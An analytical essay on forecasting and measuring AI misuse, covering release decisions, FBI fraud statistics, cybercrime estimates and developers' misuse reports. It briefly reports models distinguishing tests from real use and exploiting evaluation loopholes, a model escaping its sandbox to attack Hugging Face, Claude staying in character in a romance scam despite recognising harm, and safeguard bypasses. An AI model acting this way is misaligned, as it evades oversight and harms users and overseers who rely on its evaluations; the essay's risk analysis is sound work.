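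OpenAI's criteria provide part of the reply. A warning of harm "by means that nobody has yet thought of" fails the test of plausibility because it describes no causal pathway. A pathway divides a frightening claim into steps that specialists can dispute, and a capability test can produce evidence against the claim. A novice who wanted to build a virus would need a workable plan and then success in the laboratory, and researchers have tested AI's help with both. The Active Site trial detected no improvement in how many novices finished, which was at least some evidence against an immediate danger from the models of mid-2025.

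The reply works better for excluding a danger than for ranking it. A model that cannot help with an essential step is unlikely to cause the harm by that route. If the model can help, testers still don't know whether anyone will try, so most of the uncertainty about the harm's probability remains. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit in some of its evaluations, which can help rule out that a model has reached a danger threshold but cannot establish that it has. The company has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is a cautious way to decide on safeguards, but it makes it harder to remove a danger from the list than to add one.

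Reassuring test results are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability. A low score is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model could have scored higher.

Mowshowitz argues, by contrast, that OpenAI's criteria exclude too much. The framework's first version had a threat category for "unknown unknowns", which the second version dropped. He thinks it is hopeless to defend only against threats the company can describe in advance, especially once models are more capable than their testers. He also objects to giving a danger lower priority because nobody can measure it yet. OpenAI does some research on such dangers so that it can test for them later. Mowshowitz wants the company to judge them qualitatively in the meantime and to treat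 a suspected High capability as a real one.

A company can be unprepared for a danger it has already described. In April 2025 OpenAI warned that a model might get around sandboxing, which confines a program to an isolated environment. The model that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped in this way. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because, by its chief scientist's account, the company had underestimated what the model could do. For dangers that nobody can describe, tests are hard to design, so general monitoring may be a better defence.

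## The case that every release decision rests on forecasts

When a developer decides whether to release a new model, criminals have not yet had a chance to use it. Any estimate of its effect on fraud is therefore a prediction, and so is any estimate of its effect on biological weapons. On this view, evaluators should ask how much of each prediction rests on data instead of sorting harms into known and speculative ones.

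The data may be out of date. In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that used an AI to do much of its hacking. By September 2026 the company had found the same method among every type of attacker it investigated, including people working alone. An estimate based on how hackers worked in early 2025 would not have included this change.

Developers also have less reason to rely on their models' limited capabilities. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models had so far been safe to release because they were not capable enough to cause severe harm, even without safeguards, but that it expected this to change soon. Once models are that capable, a developer has to predict how well its safeguards will hold against people who have not yet tried to break them.

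### Two formulas

For an amplified harm, the forecast has two terms:

*Added damage = baseline × proportional increase due to AI*

Suppose, without the new model, internet crime would cost victims $20 billion next year, close to the FBI's total for 2025. If the model raises losses by 2%, it adds $400 million, and a 10% rise adds $2 billion. The $20 billion already includes some crime assisted by older models, so the percentage covers only what the new model adds.

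This formula doesn't work for a net-new harm, because any percentage of a baseline near zero is still near zero. The forecaster has to build the estimate from other terms:

*Expected damage = attempts × chance of success × consequence*

If ten groups a year tried to cause a pandemic with a model's help, each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a pandemic would cost $1 trillion, the expected damage would be $1 billion a year.

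| Term | Evidence at release | What the forecaster still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline for fraud | Complaints and losses from past years | Unreported losses and next year's level |
| Proportional increase in fraud | Criminals' use of older models, and experiments with volunteers | How criminals will use the new model, and how often its safeguards will stop them |
| Attempts to build a pathogen | No known attempts by novices using AI, and a few worrying cases involving scientists | How many people will try, and whether a better model will encourage more of them |
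| Chance of success | Capability evaluations, and laboratory trials with harmless stand-ins | How real attackers would do on the whole task |
| Consequence | Natural epidemics and computer simulations | The pathogen and the public response |

The fraud estimate has good data for only one of its two terms, the baseline. Suppose the baseline is accurate to within a factor of two, and every other term in both formulas to within a factor of ten. If the errors are independent, they combine on a logarithmic scale as the square root of the sum of their squares. The fraud estimate would typically be accurate to within a factor of about 11, and the pathogen estimate to within a factor of about 54. These accuracies are invented, but they show that a precise baseline removes little of the error when nobody knows the percentage that multiplies it.

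A developer can influence some of the terms in the formulas. Restricting access reduces the number of attempts, and safeguards reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds. Capability tests help estimate the chance of success and, less directly, the proportional increase in fraud, but not the number of attempts.

### A report on last season's models

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes selected notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic's most capable models in that period were Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with the same underlying model but much stronger safeguards. Anthropic found only one case of misuse involving any of these three models. It was illicit distillation, in which a company covertly collects a model's answers on a large scale to train its own. All the other cases involved less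 capable Claude models.

Fable 5 may be missing from the report because it was available for too little time. It came out on 9 June, went offline on 12 June and returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so the public had it for just over two of the nine months. Even if reportable misuse happened once a month on average, the chance of seeing no cases in two months would be about 14%. But a short period on the market doesn't necessarily keep a model out of the report, because Opus 5 came out after Fable 5 and does appear in it. A customer of an unauthorised reseller used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour.

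Fable 5's safeguards may also have worked. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to extract Fable's hacking skills and gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results. Anthropic saw Zhipu's employees switch to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. This is good evidence that Fable's safeguards stopped a skilled opponent, although Zhipu went elsewhere. Before launch, outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours testing Fable and found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. However, Anthropic disclosed that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short test.

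Restricted access could explain the lack of cases for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations, but not the lack of cases for Fable. The restriction also didn't fully work. A handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group still had access two weeks later. The group was reportedly not using the model for cyberattacks.

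Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. It kept records of Fable conversations for 30 days, which helped it look for patterns, but criminals can make each conversation seem harmless. In the dating-app case, the instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, pointed out that Anthropic gave no overall figures for the misuse it detects. Without them, outsiders cannot compare the rates for Fable and Opus.

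The Zhipu and Opus 5 cases make effective safeguards the best-supported explanation for Fable, but two months is too short to estimate how often those safeguards fail. The finding was also out of date when it appeared, because Anthropic had already launched Fable 5.1, a more capable model with looser safeguards.

### Trends, monitoring and withdrawal

The main reply to this argument is that some forecasts are much better than others. A long record narrows what a forecaster can reasonably expect, even if it doesn't settle the answer. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend. Someone following the trend would have expected a model this capable, but at a later date. That error is small compared with not knowing whether a novice will ever build a pathogen, though seven months matter a great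 deal to people who need to repair their software.

Trends can also change speed. The UK government estimates that AI's hacking capabilities now double every four months, down from eight, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS. Over a year, capabilities would grow 2.8-fold at the older rate and eightfold at the newer one. Neither figure is an estimate of how much more money criminals will steal.

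Developers who host a model on computers they control can also correct a bad forecast, because they can watch how people use the model, ban accounts and withdraw it. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's 2025 rules, describes the misuse of hosted models as relatively low-stakes for this reason. People will probably misuse a model on a small scale first, and the developer will probably notice before anyone misuses it on a large scale.

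A developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable a request every minute, and according to his published log, the last reply came just before 10 pm Eastern (Willison, 2026).

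The government acted on evidence of a weakness rather than a crime. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same, and trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that such a narrow finding should not lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Early signs of misuse will often be just as ambiguous, so the power to withdraw a model protects people only if someone is willing to act on disputed evidence.

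Banning users doesn't always keep them out either. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, but the operator was back within days. Withdrawing a model also cannot recover what other companies have already copied from it. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in a distillation campaign against its models that it attributes to Alibaba. In its own research, Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous skills even if few of the copied exchanges concern them, and the original model's safeguards do not carry over.

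The reply is weakest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer cannot switch off those copies or see what people do with them. Small-scale misuse may still come before serious harm, but the developer would have to learn of it from victims or the police, and could then change only its next model. Hosting a model for some months before publishing the weights would provide some data, but only from people willing to use a service that might be monitoring them.

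It also fails for harms that arrive all at once, as an engineered pandemic could. Failed attempts would improve the forecast less than one might expect, because even 100 known failures in a row would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%, and most failures would stay secret. AI Lab Watch accepts this limit in a footnote, where it doubts that experience with past models is useful if misuse by even a single team would be unacceptable. OpenAI's rules follow the same logic by requiring safeguards before release for a model that reaches its High threshold, and during development for one that reaches Critical.

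Monitoring can still catch preparations. Anthropic discovered the virologists' platform after an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Someone who described the work more carefully might not have set off the filter.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can also gather data before releasing a model to everyone. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, and the company wanted to give the industry time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Anthropic planned to use what it learned about the model when deciding how to release and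 safeguard later ones.

Fable 5 followed nine weeks later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic had offered a public version after considering no existing safeguards sufficient. When Fable's filters detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, they passed it to the weaker Opus 4.8. At first the filters caught almost all biology questions, including harmless ones.

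Anthropic had no biological attack to point to when it made that choice. It relied partly on capability tests, including one in which its Mythos-class models did better than specialised software at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Anthropic also cited concern about well-resourced malicious actors, which is a judgement about how many attempts there would be. It had investigated the chikungunya case the month before, so observed behaviour may have informed that part of the forecast.

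Anthropic then relaxed the safeguards in steps. A more precise filter reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.1 could look for software flaws but not write code to exploit them, and its hacking filters activated about 60% less often per session in Anthropic's programming tool. In November, Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic described its safeguards as equally strong, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The misuse report's finding about Fable therefore concerns safeguards that Anthropic has since changed several times.

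Releasing a model in stages provides better data on safeguards that are too strict than on safeguards that are too weak. Honest users complain when a filter blocks a harmless question, so the developer soon learns of the error. An attacker who gets a dangerous answer has good reason to keep quiet. The partners in the first stage were also defenders chosen for their trustworthiness, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what criminals would do. Developers can hire people to attack the safeguards. Outside testers did this for Fable 5.1, and Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. But those testers, like the volunteers in a laboratory trial, are stand-ins for real attackers.

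A later stage can also reduce what the developer sees. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, until a new system was ready, eligible business customers could use the model without Anthropic keeping their data. That system will store the records on the customers' cloud infrastructure and, by default, leave any human review to them. Such customers are unlikely to be criminals, but criminals can steal their access keys. In one case from the September report, hackers used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

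## Can AI's share of fraud and cybercrime be measured?

Knowing how much fraud AI has already added would help forecast how much a new model will add. The best-known figure comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026. This edition was the first in the series' 25 years to include a section on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*.

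The 22,364 complaints involving AI made up 2.2% of the total for 2025 but accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in reported losses, or about 4.3%. Total losses rose 26% in a year. The share of losses that AI caused could be much smaller or much larger than 4.3%.

### What the FBI counted

The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it contains any reference to artificial intelligence. This would include complaints from someone who thinks a caller cloned their grandson's voice and from someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading robot", even if the thieves used no AI. It would leave out someone who texted a chatbot for a month and took it for a person, because they would have no reason to mention AI.

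The last group may be large. Only 2.7% of people who reported romance or confidence fraud mentioned AI. In investment fraud, complaints mentioning AI accounted for $632 million of $8.6 billion in losses, or about 7%. Yet $7.2 billion of those investment losses came from cryptocurrency scams, which the FBI attributes largely to the kind of Southeast Asian operation that Gressel and colleagues studied. If the 34 insiders who reported using ChatGPT daily are typical, AI played some part in scams that caused about a third of all reported losses. Thirty-four people cannot represent a whole industry, but their answers suggest that 7% is too low.

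The FBI also thinks that many victims fail to notice AI, and it cites the gap between the $632 million and the $8.6 billion as proof. The gap alone proves little, because it would also exist if most scammers did not use AI. The interviews are better evidence. People aged 60 and over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% for everyone else. Older people may be less likely to recognise AI, which would support the FBI's view, or scammers may use it less against them.

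Even a perfect count of scams that used AI would not measure AI's effect, because many of those scams would have succeeded anyway. A scammer who translates messages with ChatGPT might otherwise have used an older translation program and stolen the same amount. Two invented cases show how much this matters:

- If AI was involved only in the $893 million, and victims would have kept 10% of that money without it, AI added $89 million, or 0.4% of all reported losses.
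- If AI was involved in all $7.2 billion of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and victims would have kept half of that money without it, AI added $3.6 billion, or 17%.

The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This doesn't show that AI makes scams more lucrative, because investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, made up about a fifth of the AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints.

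The label is also a little unreliable. One table in the FBI's report lists 7,623 complaints that involved both AI and cryptocurrency, with losses of $659 million. Another lists 8,712 complaints and $742 million in losses for what should be the same group.

These figures also cannot show whether AI-related fraud is growing, because the FBI did not record it in 2023 or 2024. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. Even if all AI-related losses were new that year, complaints that did not mention AI account for at least $3.4 billion of the rise.

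The totals for earlier years do not show an obvious AI effect either:

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so losses grew fastest before criminals could use it. AI may still have increased fraud, since growth might have slowed even more without it. To find out, a researcher needs to estimate what losses would have been without ChatGPT.

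### Before and after ChatGPT

Interrupted time series analysis is one way to make that estimate. A researcher fits a line to the data from before an event, extends it past the event to serve as the counterfactual, and measures how far the later data depart from it. Medical researchers often use this method when they cannot run a randomised trial, for example to judge a health policy that began everywhere on the same day.

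Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, applied it to two collections of reports. The first came from AbuseIPDB, a website where system administrators report the internet (IP) addresses of computers that attack or spam them. It contained 464 million reported addresses from January 2022 to October 2023. The second came from Chainabuse, where people report cryptocurrency scams, and contained 281,115 reports from January 2021 to October 2023. For both, Luu and Samuel fitted this equation to the weekly counts:

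*Yₜ = β₀ + β₁ × Timeₜ + β₂ × Interventionₜ + β₃ × Time after interventionₜ + εₜ*

*Yₜ* is the number of reports in week *t*, and *β₀* is the starting level. *Time* counts the weeks since the data began, so *β₁* is the weekly rise or fall before ChatGPT's release. *Intervention* is 0 before the release and 1 after it, so *β₂* is the immediate change in level. *Time after intervention* counts the weeks since the release, so *β₃* is the change in slope, and the slope after the release is *β₁ + β₃*. The last term, *εₜ*, is the variation the other terms don't explain.

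| Estimate | Malicious IP addresses per week | Crypto-scam reports per week |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the release (*β₁*) | +14,110 | +4.2 |
| Jump at the release (*β₂*) | +1,120,000 | +722 |
| Change in slope (*β₃*) | −16,670 | +10.2 |
| 95% interval for the jump | 625,000 to 1,610,000 | 416 to 1,028 |

The earlier trends predicted about 4.6 million malicious addresses and 950 scam reports a week at the end of November 2022, so the jumps were increases of roughly 24% and 76%.

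The slopes are less clear. Reports of malicious addresses had been rising by about 14,000 a week, then began falling by about 2,600 a week, but the change was not statistically significant. If both trends had continued, the count would have returned to its predicted path after about 67 weeks, but the data stop after 48. The weekly increase in reports of crypto scams grew from about four to about 14, which Luu and Samuel describe as a sustained increase.

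Luu and Samuel's follow-up check weakens that description. Busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks, a pattern called autocorrelation. Ordinary regression treats each week as independent, so it makes its estimates look too precise. Luu and Samuel reran both analyses with a model that allows for autocorrelation, and for crypto scams they also controlled for the price of Bitcoin. The jumps remained significant, but the estimated jump in scam reports now ranged from 58 to 1,342 a week. The change in the slope of scam reports was no longer significant (p = 0.26).

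### What else changed in late 2022

The method can show that reports rose around the time ChatGPT came out, but something else that changed in those weeks could have caused the rise.

Crypto prices could explain the estimated jump, because a boom attracts both investors and thieves. Luu and Samuel's control for the price of Bitcoin barely changed their estimate, which counts against the simplest form of this explanation. But that control would capture little of the effect of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX going bankrupt less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release. The bankruptcy left many customers worried about their money. Some may have fallen for fake recovery services, and others may have started to report old losses.

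Changes in reporting are harder to rule out. Companies can connect their security systems to AbuseIPDB, so a few large firms joining in late 2022 could have raised the count without any increase in attacks. Chainabuse would receive more reports if more victims heard of it. Luu and Samuel did not control for the number of people or companies reporting to either site.

The speed of the jump is also a reason for doubt. If criminals had to learn what a chatbot was good for, its effect should have built up over months, yet the model's estimate is an extra 1.1 million malicious addresses a week from the release onward. It is not obvious how a chatbot that writes text and simple code would let attackers use so many more computers so soon. Not all criminals took to the new tools with enthusiasm, either. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) found that AI terms are a very small part of the discussion of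 fraud on the underground forum Dread.

One standard way to check such a result is to repeat the analysis with false release dates, such as March or August 2022, to see whether jumps of this size also appear without a release. Another is to add a control series, a similar count that AI should not have affected. Luu and Samuel recommend a control series but did not use one, and they urge caution about cause and effect. A crude before-and-after comparison of the FBI's totals would give the opposite impression, since growth in losses fell from 49% in 2022 to 21% in 2023. Luu and Samuel's results are good evidence that reports to these two sites increased around the end of 2022, but weak evidence that ChatGPT was the reason.

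### How large is the total?

Another approach is to estimate total worldwide losses and ask how large an AI effect would have to be to be detectable. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) did this in *Global Cybercrime Damages* for GovAI, a non-profit research organisation. They reviewed 27 existing estimates, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Some of the largest came from models of what attackers could destroy rather than what they had destroyed. One of these models treated every asset a company owned, even cornfields, as vulnerable to hackers.

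Their own estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It has three parts.

The first, about $200 billion, is what attacks and the cleanup after them cost businesses and public bodies. It starts from a British government survey of 2,180 businesses. In the previous year, 43% had suffered a breach or attack, and 16% of those had suffered real harm. Each harmed business's worst incident cost £8,260 on average. Multiplying these figures and converting to dollars gives about $726 per business. Lukosiute and colleagues tripled that to include each firm's other incidents, and they call the choice of multiplier a subjective judgement. They then multiplied by 1.4 million British businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by about 32 to scale from Britain's economy to the world's.

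The second part, also about $200 billion, is money stolen from individuals. This estimate is based on a 2020 survey in which Breen, Herley and Redmiles asked about 10,000 Americans about six kinds of cybercrime. Losses averaged $49 per adult, and more than three-quarters of that came from bank and credit-card fraud. Lukosiute and colleagues adjusted for inflation and for crimes the survey left out, then scaled the result to the United States and the world.

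The adjustment for missing crimes strongly affects the estimate. The six crimes made up about 30% of individual cybercrime in the FBI's complaints when Breen and colleagues did their research, but Lukosiute and colleagues also give 14% for 2024. Their table lists 14% as the input, while the formula beside it uses 30%. The published result is $240 billion, but the formula gives about $207 billion with 30% and $444 billion with 14%. Using 14% would raise the overall total from about $500 billion to roughly $740 billion, which is still inside the 90% interval.

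The last part, about $100 billion, is spending on defence. Market research firms put worldwide cybersecurity spending in 2024 at between $155 billion and $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues took about $200 billion as the midpoint. They assumed that half of it went on prevention and counted only that half, because the rest may already be included in the cost of cleaning up after attacks.

The total leaves out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations and victims' distress. It is still more useful than a range from tens of billions to tens of trillions, and readers can see each assumption and change it.

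### Why a large effect could go unseen

If AI raised the $500 billion baseline by 20%, it would add $100 billion a year, enough to reach some AI companies' danger thresholds. A 2% rise would add $10 billion, and a 0.2% rise $1 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues think a 20% rise could come simply from criminals doing familiar things more efficiently. But the rise needed to add $100 billion depends on the baseline. If the true total is $100 billion, it would have to double, and if it is $1 trillion, a 10% rise would be enough.

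The data are "too incomplete and ambiguous" for anyone to detect a gradual AI-driven increase directly, according to GovAI's research summary *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*.

The FBI's annual totals illustrate why AI's share of losses is hard to measure. Over the last five years, annual growth in reported losses ranged from 21% to 64%, with a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. If AI added 20% to losses in one year, that would be about as large as an ordinary difference between years. An effect of 2% would be about a ninth of that difference.

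More years of data would help detect the larger effect but not the smaller one. Suppose AI added a constant amount to growth every year, and researchers knew exactly what average growth would have been without it. The uncertainty in the observed average shrinks with the square root of the number of years. Researchers could detect an extra 20 percentage points a year after about four years, but detecting an extra two points would take more than 300 years.

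Changes in reporting rates could hide an effect of the same size or create the appearance of one. In 2016 the head of the FBI's complaint centre thought that only 10% to 12% of American victims reported the crime. If the rate rose from 10% to 12%, recorded losses would go up by about 20% with no increase in crime. Lukosiute and colleagues also scaled the FBI's 2024 total up to the world, and got about $630 billion assuming that victims report 10% of crimes and $70 billion assuming they report 90%.

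AI also helps defenders, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers do. If total fraud and cybercrime stayed flat, AI could have had no effect, or it could have helped both sides a great deal. The difference matters to a company deciding what to test, because a model might add to crime even while other AI tools reduce it.

### What would separate AI's effect

Surveys of randomly chosen people would remove much of the reporting problem, because researchers would ask everyone in the sample instead of waiting for victims to come forward. But the surveys would need to be large. In the 2020 American survey, about 1.1% of people had lost money to bank or card fraud in the past year. To have a 50% chance of detecting a 20% rise in that rate, researchers would need to survey about 18,000 people before the rise and another 18,000 after it. For a 2% rise, they would need about 1.8 million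 each time. Surveys also depend on what victims know, so they can measure fraud much better than they can measure AI's part in it.

A control group would help separate AI's effect from causes that affect all crime at once, such as a recession or a change in how people report crime. Researchers would choose a crime that AI helps with and one that it does not, then subtract the growth of the second from the growth of the first. This difference-in-differences comparison assumes that the two crimes would have grown at the same rate without AI.

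The FBI's figures for people aged 60 and over show how much an estimate of AI's effect depends on which crime is used as a control. Their losses to investment fraud rose by 92% in 2025. Two possible controls are SIM swapping, in which a thief persuades a phone company to transfer the victim's number, and credit-card and cheque fraud, because few victims of either mentioned AI. Losses to SIM swapping rose by 6%, which suggests AI added 86 percentage points to the growth of investment fraud. Losses to card and cheque fraud rose by 113%, which suggests AI reduced that growth by 21 points. Neither estimate is believable. A convincing study would need several control crimes whose losses had followed the same trend as investment fraud losses for years before ChatGPT. It would also have to check whether criminals were leaving the control crimes for ones that AI makes easier, since that would exaggerate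 AI's effect.

Researchers could also use differences in when people get access to a model. If a model reaches some places months before others, and fraud rises first in the places that get it first, a worldwide cause such as a crypto boom becomes a less likely explanation. But a scammer in Cambodia can rob somebody in Canada, and resellers already give people in unsupported countries access to Claude. Comparing languages may work better than comparing places. When a new model becomes fluent in a language that earlier models wrote badly, speakers of that language become easier targets wherever the scammers live. Researchers could compare fraud against them with fraud against speakers of languages that earlier models already wrote well.

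The sudden withdrawal of a model offers a similar test in reverse. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted almost three weeks, but it would have been a poor test for fraud because criminals could still use older models, and a romance scam can take longer than that before the victim pays.

Investigators can look for AI's role in hacking by checking malicious software for signs of AI-generated code. Lukosiute and colleagues recommend this, along with monitoring other indicators such as changes in the workforce of scam compounds. Workforce changes are ambiguous because operators might need fewer trafficked workers if AI replaced them, or want more if AI made each one more profitable.

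Traces of AI use in malware code are more direct evidence than victims' reports. But attackers can remove them, and some traces may come from AI-written code that criminals copied from honest programmers. A rising share of samples with traces would show that attackers were using AI more, but not how many attacks they would have failed to carry out without it. Comparing the damage from malware with and without traces would not settle that either, because the most skilled attackers may be the best at both using AI and hiding it.

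## What developers' misuse reports reveal and leave out

An AI developer can see criminals' use of its model in the requests that pass through its systems, rather than having to infer it from malware or a victim's memory. Several developers publish reports of the misuse they find. These reports are the most direct evidence of how offenders use AI, but the developers decide which cases to investigate and publish.

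### From automated flag to published case

An investigation can begin when an automated filter flags a request, as with the chikungunya grant application. It can also begin when general checks for account abuse flag an account. Anthropic often catches accounts from reseller networks in China this way, and most of the dating-app studio's accounts came through such networks.

Human investigators then read many conversations together, because single requests can look innocent. A procurement manager in Moscow asked Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotes and tender documents, which sounds like ordinary office work. The manager's briefings to a director showed that the aim was to evade European trade controls.

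Next the investigators try to work out who is behind the accounts, using clues such as language, online aliases, choice of targets and shared internet connections. They are often only partly certain of the answer. In one surveillance case, Anthropic had "high confidence" that two groups of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only "medium confidence" that the actor was a contractor rather than a Chinese government body. Another group, which was building software for attack drones, claimed to have funding from Russia's defence ministry, but Anthropic could not verify this.

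The company then bans the accounts and may pass what it knows to governments, other developers and victims. A ban doesn't always undo the harm. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban interrupted the design work, but the finished system runs on the customer's own computers with other models.

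Finally, the company chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic writes that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. It describes six cases involving conventional weapons, five involving biology and one consumer scam, but these counts don't show how common each kind of misuse is.

The hacking cases show what Anthropic means when it judges uplift by speed, scale and depth. As evidence of speed, one group went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, which is evidence of scale. Depth is harder to identify, but an example might be the team, including two undergraduates, that used Claude to find several unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic directly observed what these people did with Claude, but not how long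 they would have needed without it.

### The dating apps in numbers

The dating-app network is one of the best-counted cases in the report, and it shows how far the counts go.

| Quantity, over two weeks in April 2026 | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|
| AI personas | More than 4,700 |
| People who talked with them | At least 25,000 |
| Messages | About 2.36 million |
| AI profiles for each real person's profile | About three |
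| Money that users paid | No figure |
| Users who suspected a bot | No figure, though the studio tracked them |
| What human staff would have achieved | No estimate |

The messages average no more than about 94 per user, or seven a day. Use could have varied widely, since some users may have left after one exchange and others may have chatted for hours.

The amount of money the studio took is unknown. It would be $25,000 if 5% of the 25,000 users spent $20 each, or $1 million if 20% spent $200 each. Multiplying 25,000 by 26 would not give a yearly total of victims, because many of the same people may have stayed from one fortnight to the next. Even the studio's accounts would not show how much worse off the victims were, because some would otherwise have spent money on an honest dating app.

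The missing human baseline can be roughly estimated. The network handled about 169,000 messages a day. A person sending one message a minute for eight hours would send 480, so the studio would have needed about 350 people each day. At three messages a minute, it would have needed about 120. The scam division that Gressel and colleagues described had around 260 people texting, so criminals already run operations of this size by hand. AI's main contribution was therefore probably to make the network cheaper to run, not to make it possible. The savings depend on wages and on whether human staff would have kept users paying for longer.

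The case has no loss figure, but it shows a failure that evaluators could test for. In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Some of these exchanges involved users who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

Other developers find similar businesses. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. This second case shows that the dating apps were not an isolated example, but two cases don't show how common such businesses are.

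### What Google and OpenAI can see

Google has a wider view of hacking than Anthropic because it owns Mandiant, a firm that victims call in after a break-in. According to CyberInsider, Google's September 2026 report drew on Mandiant's investigations and on activity detected on Google's own platforms. Google can therefore start with a victim and work back to the AI, even when the AI came from another company. In one case, a criminal planned, built and launched a campaign to steal login details in under six hours and collected thousands of them. Google's researchers thought the techniques were familiar but the speed and independence of the AI agents were new.

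Google's assessment changed quickly during 2026. In February, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described "productivity gains" for attackers. By May, Google was describing the "industrial-scale application" of AI. In September, it had still not seen attackers use AI to find and exploit unknown software flaws in real targets without human help. In November, it announced what its analysts believe was the first attack that AI ran from start to finish (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). That attack used flaws that software makers had just fixed, not the unknown flaws Google had referred to in September.

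"Fully automated" can also mislead, because Google placed the threat at "Stage 5", which still involves at least one human operator, according to Mancini (2026) in The Hill. Presumably someone set the system up and the AI did the rest. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said the attacks exploited unfixed problems much faster and on a larger scale, without relying on "groundbreaking methods".

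Google publishes one count over time, of previously unknown flaws under attack. Otto reports that it recorded 22 in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. But the count covers all attackers, whether or not they used AI. Counting AI-written attack code instead could overstate the threat, because the code may not work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two serious flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most of these programs were probably written by AI, and most didn't work.

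Another difficulty is that a campaign's impact rating may not show how much AI contributed to it. OpenAI's latest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), covers a Russian and an Iranian propaganda campaign and discusses the impact of each. The Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated their campaign Category 5, the first it has disrupted at that level. But the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to make campaign material. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) explains that much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees who did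 not know they were working for Russians.

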